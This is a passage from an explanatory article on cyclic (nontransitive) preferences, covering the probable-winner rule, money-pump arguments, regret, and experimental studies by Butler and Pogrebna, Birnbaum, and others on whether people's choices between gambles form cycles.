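Fanning-in has the strangest consequences. Suppose one gamble pays nothing with probability 1% and otherwise $100, while another pays $99 with some small probability and otherwise $100. Someone who follows the rule is indifferent between them when the chance of getting $99 is about 1.01%. Under the rule, losing the whole $100 is barely worse than losing $1, because either counts as one defeat. Blavatskyy therefore treats the rule as a simple shortcut for gambles with equal or similar expected values, and it would be a poor guide to buying insurance.

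### The case against the rule, and the case for it

Because choosing the likelier winner is appealing, Blyth doubted that rational preferences must be transitive. In a comment published with Blyth's paper, the statistician John Pratt argued instead that if a way of choosing conflicts with transitivity or with the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the way of choosing is at fault. He held that the paradoxes expose weaknesses in rules that look plausible at first.

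Another of Blyth's examples, which Saari mentions, supports Pratt's side. One option can be almost certain to pay more than another that stochastically dominates it, provided the two payoffs are linked. For example, in a draw from tickets numbered 1 to 100, option Y pays the ticket's number in dollars. Option X pays 50 cents more than Y on tickets 1 to 99, but only 50 cents on ticket 100. X therefore pays more in 99 draws out of 100. But X's possible payoffs, in order, are $0.50, $1.50 and so on up to $99.50, while Y's are $1, $2 and so on up to $100. Y gives at least as good a chance of reaching any amount, and its average payoff is 50 cents higher. Anyone who cares only about how much money they receive, and not about which option pays more on a given draw, should take Y.

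In a contest for a fixed prize, X is clearly the right choice. Bar-Hillel and Margalit base their defence of cyclic choice on such cases. Like Blyth, they hold that people are entitled to maximise whatever they care about, even if this leads to a cycle. A bettor whose winnings depend only on who finishes first has coherent aims, and the cycle in the bets reflects a cycle among the runners.

They find the pie example much less convincing. A diner's pleasure depends mainly on how good their own pie is, and most people would rather eat a delicious pie that is second best on the tray than a horrible one that is the best of the day. Other cases lie in between. Someone may prefer being the best-dressed person among poor dressers to being better dressed in a smarter crowd. Even open conflict is not always purely competitive, since losing a limited war could be better than winning a nuclear one.

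Regret can make a private choice comparative too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit give three gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| B | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| C | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble gives an equal chance of $100, $200 or $300, so all three have the same expected utility. But A is $100 ahead of B in two events and $200 behind in one. A gambler who gets more satisfaction from two small leads than from one large lead will choose A over B, and by the same reasoning B over C and C over A. Whether this is irrational depends on whether the satisfaction of having chosen well is a legitimate part of what the gambler wants. Expected utility theory can't settle that, since it takes people's aims as given.

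Butler and Blavatskyy go further and conclude that intransitive choices under risk can be justified. They compare a person weighing the features of risky options with an electorate combining its members' votes. The analogy explains how a cycle can arise, but it doesn't by itself justify one. A client can avoid the cycle by valuing each portfolio separately, whereas an electorate has no comparable value to use unless its members agree on how to measure one.

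### The money pump

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that they leave a person open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look attractive but together lose money. Suppose a client owns portfolio B, with payoffs in dollars, and uses the probable-winner rule. A trader makes three offers before the payoffs are known:

1. The client can swap B for A by paying 50 cents. After the fee, A pays $3.50 or $0.50, and it still beats B's $3 with probability 2/3. The client accepts.
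2. The client can swap A for C by paying another 50 cents. C now pays $4.50 or $1.50 against A's $4 or $1, and still wins with probability 5/9. The client accepts.
3. The client can swap C for B by paying a final 50 cents. B now pays $2.50 against C's $5 or $2, and still wins with probability 2/3. The client accepts.

Each comparison leaves out the fees already paid, because they reduce both sides equally. The client again owns B but has lost $1.50, half of what B pays, and would lose the other half in a second round. The pump works with any fee below one dollar, because the rule treats a narrow win the same as a wide one.

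A client can avoid most of the loss by reasoning backwards, but only if they can foresee the trader's later offers. If refusing an offer ends the trading, accepting C means ending up with B after two more fees, and A is likely to beat B. The client would therefore pay once for A and then stop.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit reply that the money pump fails altogether against people in a competition. Suppose X beats Y with probability 0.55, Y beats Z with probability 0.6, and Z beats X with probability 0.65. Someone has bet on X in a race against Y. A trader offers, for a fee, to move the bet to Z, who usually beats X. The bettor refuses because Z isn't in the race.

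The trader might instead offer to replace Y with Z in the race and move the bet to Z. That raises the chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65, so the bettor may be willing to pay a fee for it. But the bettor then has the best available bet and won't pay for another change. With Efron's dice, a player who has the favoured die in any link of the main cycle would pay nothing to move to another link, because the chance of winning is 2/3 in all four.

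The same reply applies to the fund manager's employee. If a colleague holds B, an employee holding A wins with probability 2/3. Swapping A for C would cut this to 1/3, because the colleague still holds B. The reply doesn't apply to the client, who has no rival and whose final payoff is smaller by exactly the fees.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit extend their reply to regret, where it seems less secure. The rival in a race stays the same unless someone changes the race, but a trader can give a regretful person a new comparison just by making an offer. If the person regrets only the latest option they rejected, each of the three trades can look attractive in turn. They escape the money pump only if they also consider earlier rejected options or the fees.

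### Does "A against B" restore transitivity?

The bettor's choices stop looking cyclic if each option includes the rival. In the fund manager's contest, an employee chooses between "A against B" and "B against A", not simply between A and B. The three portfolios give six such options:

| Option | Chance of the reward |
|---|---|
| A against B | 2/3 |
| B against C | 2/3 |
| C against A | 5/9 |
| A against C | 4/9 |
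| B against A | 1/3 |
| C against B | 1/3 |

These options have a transitive ranking because each has one probability of winning. Bar-Hillel and Margalit similarly argue that it makes no sense to call runner X a better bet than runner Y without naming the race, since X is the better bet when the two run against each other, but Y is a better bet than X against Z.

Under the new description, none of the three original choices shares an option with another, so no pattern in them could violate transitivity. Someone who chose A over B, B over C and C over A out of pure confusion would satisfy transitivity just as the employee does. Transitivity can rule out a set of choices only if we ask further questions, such as whether the employee would rather hold A against B or C against A.

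One also needs a reason to treat "A against B" and "A against C" as different options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest asking whether the experience of having A depends on what the person gave up for it. For the employee, the distinction is real because the rival portfolio determines who gets the reward. For a client who cares only about money, A pays the same whatever the alternative was, so relabelling the options would only hide the mistake that the money pump exploits.

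The ranking of the six options doesn't identify a best portfolio either. An employee who must commit to one before learning the rival's choice needs a forecast of that choice, or a random strategy like the one for Efron's dice. Comparing the portfolios in pairs and dropping the loser each time would let whoever sets the order decide the result. For example, they could make B survive by presenting A and C first, since C eliminates A and then loses to B.

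Some definitions of transitivity rule out the new description. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, defined transitivity in terms of what a person prefers in each paired comparison. By that definition, the employee's choices are intransitive even though each one is sensible. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that perhaps only choices, and not the preferences behind them, form cycles, but they concede that they cannot find out what people prefer except from what they choose.

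## Do people's choices between gambles form such cycles?

Choices are an imperfect guide to preferences. A person who picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X may have cyclic preferences, but there are two other possible explanations:

- *Error*: the person ranks the gambles consistently but sometimes picks the wrong one, for example by misreading an amount.
- *Varying preferences*: the person has a consistent ranking at any moment, but the ranking changes between one choice and the next.

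An experiment can show cyclic preferences only if it finds more cycles than these two could produce, or cycles of a kind they could not produce.

### Cycles without cyclic preferences

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three gambles produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Errors by someone with a consistent ranking usually produce fewer cycles. Suppose a person ranks X above Y and Y above Z. If they choose between X and Z at least as reliably as between the other pairs, they produce a cycle at most a quarter of the time. The rate can reach one half if X and Z are unusually hard to compare. For example, a person who always picks X over Y and Y over Z, but guesses between X and Z, produces a cycle whenever they guess Z, which is half the time.

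Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, worked out the limits for two kinds of varying preference. In the first, a person draws one sample outcome from each of two gambles, picks the gamble with the higher outcome, and draws again for the next comparison. Such a person produces a cycle at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. These gambles reach the limit:

- A pays 4 with probability 1/3, otherwise 1.
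- B pays 3 with probability 2/3, otherwise 0.
- C always pays 2.

A beats B with probability 5/9, B beats C with probability 2/3, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The person therefore picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 5/9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 20/81. The opposite cycle has probability 4/9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/81, so the total probability of a cycle is 24/81 = 8/27, or about 30%. Three dice chosen to make the smallest of the three winning probabilities as large as possible, 0.618, would give slightly fewer cycles, about 29%.

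In the second kind, the person draws a complete ranking at random for each comparison. The probability of a cycle is then at most 1/3. Every ranking agrees with one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of these three choices add up to between 1 and 2. The probability of a cycle reaches its limit when each choice has probability 2/3, which happens if the person draws the rankings of Condorcet's three voters equally often. The cycle formed by these three choices then has probability 8/27, and the reverse cycle has probability 1/27.

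Rubinstein and Segal concluded that a low rate of cycles doesn't prove that people have stable, transitive preferences, because someone with no fixed preferences would also choose transitively most of the time.

### The sceptical view

Until recently, most specialists attributed observed cycles to error or varying preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Amos Tversky's classic 1969 experiment and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences was lacking.

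The psychologist Michael Birnbaum took a similar view after testing several theories that predict cycles. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 paper by Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues, reported an experiment in which gamble A dominated B and B dominated C. Many students were known to choose C over A, because the descriptions of these two gambles hide which is better. If the same students saw the dominance in the two simpler comparisons, their preferences would form a cycle. The researchers found that very few participants, if any, truly had such preferences. Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt had proposed in 2008 that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who thought cyclic preferences described more than 5% of people.

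### An experiment modelled on the dice

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, thought that earlier experiments had found few cycles because they used the wrong gambles. They designed eleven sets of three gambles, most of them with the structure of nontransitive dice. Each gamble had three equally likely payoffs. In nearly every set, one gamble (Y) paid a guaranteed sum, another (X) usually paid somewhat more than Y, and the third (Z) offered a small chance of a large prize.

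One hundred students at the University of Warwick chose one gamble from every pair, ranked all three gambles in each set, and later did both tasks again. Each student then played out one randomly selected question for real money. The two gambles in a pair were independent, like two dice.

Across ten sets, 26.5% of the patterns were cycles. The eleventh set, a control, used a kind of gamble common in earlier research, and only 6% of its patterns were cycles. The table shows the set with the most cycles, a variant of it, and the control.

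| Set | X | Y | Z | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cycles | £15, £15, £3 | £10, £10, £10 | £27, £5, £5 | 59.5% |
| Variant | £15, £15, £5 | £10, £10, £10 | £30, £3, £3 | 21% |
| Control | £12, £12, £0 | £7, £7, £7 | £28, £0, £0 | 6% |

In the first set, X beats Y and Y beats Z, each with probability 2/3, and Z beats X with probability 5/9, as in the fund manager's three portfolios. The other two sets have no such cycle, because X is more likely to beat Z than to lose to it.

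The average cycle rate of 26.5% is weak evidence by itself, since coin tosses would give 25%. The repeated choices are more informative. Students gave the same three answers in both rounds in 366 of 1,000 cases, whereas coin tosses would produce about 125. Of these 366 repeated patterns, 117 (32%) were cycles. This is a higher share than among all patterns, and it should have been lower if cycles were mostly accidents. The more consistent half of the students also produced more cycles than the less consistent half, averaging 6.2 against 4.6 out of a possible 20.

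Butler and Pogrebna used the three-way rankings to test for varying preferences. If people draw a transitive ranking at random each time, a gamble ranked first of three must also rank above each of the others, so it can't come first more often than it wins either of its pairwise choices. In the set with the most cycles, students chose the certain £10 over Z 35.5% of the time but ranked the £10 first 48.5% of the time. They chose X over the £10 28.5% of the time but ranked X first 34% of the time.

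These results count against random transitive rankings, but they don't establish cyclic preferences, because adding a third gamble may change how people compare the other two. Students chose Z over the certain £10 in 129 of 200 pairwise choices, and in 97 of those cases they put the £10 above Z when they ranked all three. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people focus on the size of the prize when they compare a gamble with a certain sum, but on the probabilities when X is also present. Blyth's diner makes the same kind of reversal, switching pies when the cafeteria adds another.

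### Most cycles ran the wrong way

Someone who follows the probable-winner rule would choose in a cycle like that of the dice: X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Most of the students' cycles ran in the opposite direction, by about 19 to 7. In the set with the most cycles, all 59 in the first round were reversed, with students choosing Y (a certain £10) over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people follow the probable-winner rule, even though the rule inspired its design.

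Butler and Pogrebna expected two opposing influences. The dice-like structure favoured the probable-winner cycle, but in most sets they also gave Z the highest expected value and Y the lowest. They took this order from experiments on *preference reversal*, which compare a likely small win with an unlikely large one and usually find cycles in the opposite direction.

Regret might explain the opposite cycle, because it gives extra weight to large differences. But Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, points out that under the standard version of regret theory examined there, this cycle can arise in the set with the most cycles only if people compare the payoffs position by position, setting X's £15, £15 and £3 against Z's £27, £5 and £5. That would make sense if one draw decided both gambles, but the gambles were independent, so any payoff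 of X could occur with any payoff of Z.

### Estimating how much is error

Birnbaum also objected to the original statistical tests. Pooled choices can form a cycle even if every person is transitive, just as the majority votes of Condorcet's three voters do. Unequal error rates can also make a transitive person look intransitive. Suppose someone always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but errs 10% of the time when comparing X with Y or Y with Z, and 30% of the time when comparing X with Z. They will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. These add up to 2.1, but without errors, the total for any random mixture of transitive rankings is at most 2.

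Birnbaum's alternative uses repeated choices to measure error. It assumes that each person's true preferences stay the same in both rounds, so if an answer changes, one of the two answers was a mistake. With an error rate of 10%, for example, a person gives the same answer twice 82% of the time, because they are right both times 81% of the time and wrong both times 1% of the time. Researchers can therefore estimate the error rate for each choice from how often people change their answers, and then estimate how many people truly hold each of the eight possible patterns.

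The reanalysis found strong evidence of cyclic preferences in three of the eleven sets. The estimated share of students with the opposite cycle was 51%, 34% and 38% in these sets, and averaged 18% over all eleven. The model fitted two of the three sets well, but it was a poor fit for the one with the most cycles, because 33 students abandoned the opposite cycle in the second round and only 13 adopted it.

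The probable-winner rule predicts the same cycle in all three sets, but no student repeated that cycle in any of them. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, accepted that the evidence for the opposite cycle was more convincing. The two researchers agreed that these students' cycles were not just errors, and that most of them did not come from picking the likely winner.

### Two follow-up experiments

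Birnbaum then tested the four sets that had shown the most cyclic behaviour. In both experiments, a single draw decided both gambles in a pair, which made it easier to see which gamble was more likely to pay more. Neither experiment repeated the original exactly, but Birnbaum expected the change to encourage cycles, if anything. The table shows the estimated share of cyclic preferences after correction for error.

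| Experiment | People | Probable-winner cycle | Opposite cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Pogrebna (2018) | 100 | 11% | 33% |
| Birnbaum (2021) | 22 | 9% | 5% |
| Birnbaum (2023) | 220 | 1% | 2% |

The figures in the first row are probably too high, because Birnbaum chose these four sets for their high rates in that experiment.

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) asked whether everyone shows cyclic preferences occasionally or a few people show them regularly. Twenty-two students made each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 short sessions. Fifteen showed no significant sign of cyclic preferences. The other seven showed them at least some of the time, three with the probable-winner cycle and four with the opposite one.

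Only one student followed the probable-winner rule throughout, and an estimated 95% of that student's true preferences matched the rule's cycle. Another almost always chose the probable winner in two sets and the gamble with the higher expected value in the other two. A third made mostly transitive choices at first, then settled into the probable-winner cycle in all four sets for the last eight sessions. Cyclic choice can therefore be deliberate and stable, but it was uncommon among these students.

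The experiment also suggests that people's preferences drift gradually, which counts against the idea that they draw a new ranking for every choice. When asked the same question again, students changed their answer 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% of the time between sessions, and most were more consistent when the sessions were closer together. If they drew a new ranking for every choice, they would change their answers equally often within and between sessions.

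Birnbaum (2023) found very few cycles in the larger experiment reported in *Dominance and transitivity*. Each of 220 students made every choice four times, and the estimated rate of cyclic preferences was about 3%. This rate was statistically significant, but Birnbaum considered it too small to build a general theory of decision making on. The most common pattern was a transitive preference for the safer gamble in every pair.

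The reason for the drop from 14% to 3% is unclear. The 2021 estimate came from only 22 people, some of whom began to cycle only after many sessions, whereas the 2023 experiment had two sessions. But the 2023 experiment was about as long as Butler and Pogrebna's, so length can't explain why their results differ.

The choice of questions may matter too. In the original design, the riskier gamble nearly always had the higher expected value, which may have encouraged some people to look for the safe option without comparing the payoffs. In the 2021 experiment, five students usually chose a guaranteed $8, or another safe option, over a gamble that was never worse and sometimes better. The 2023 experiment added questions in which the safe option was clearly better, which may have changed how people approached the rest.

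### Evidence from response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate preference from error. People tend to answer easy questions quickly and accurately, and hard ones slowly and with more mistakes. If a person usually picks X over Y and the rare choices of Y are slow, those choices were probably mistakes. They count X as preferred only if, for every time limit, the person chose X within that limit at least as often as Y. This works for any pattern of errors, provided that stronger preferences lead to faster choices.

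They applied the method to two older experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which each gamble offered a single prize. Majority choices formed cycles in 21% of the possible cases in one experiment and 15% in the other. In 54% and 90% of these cycles respectively, every choice was fast by that participant's standards, so error is an unlikely explanation. The stricter test also confirmed that a substantial proportion of the cycles reflected cyclic preferences.

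One participant preferred a 41% chance of $400 to a 38% chance of $425, and the 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, but preferred the 35% chance of $450 to the 41% chance of $400. The participant twice gave up $25 for three percentage points of probability, then gave up six points to get the $50 back. This was typical of the most common cycles in the two experiments, in which people accepted a series of small trade-offs and then reversed them all in a single choice. Choosing the probable winner, which leads to cycles with the dice, would not produce this one, because that rule ranks these three gambles by the size of the prize if separate draws decide them.
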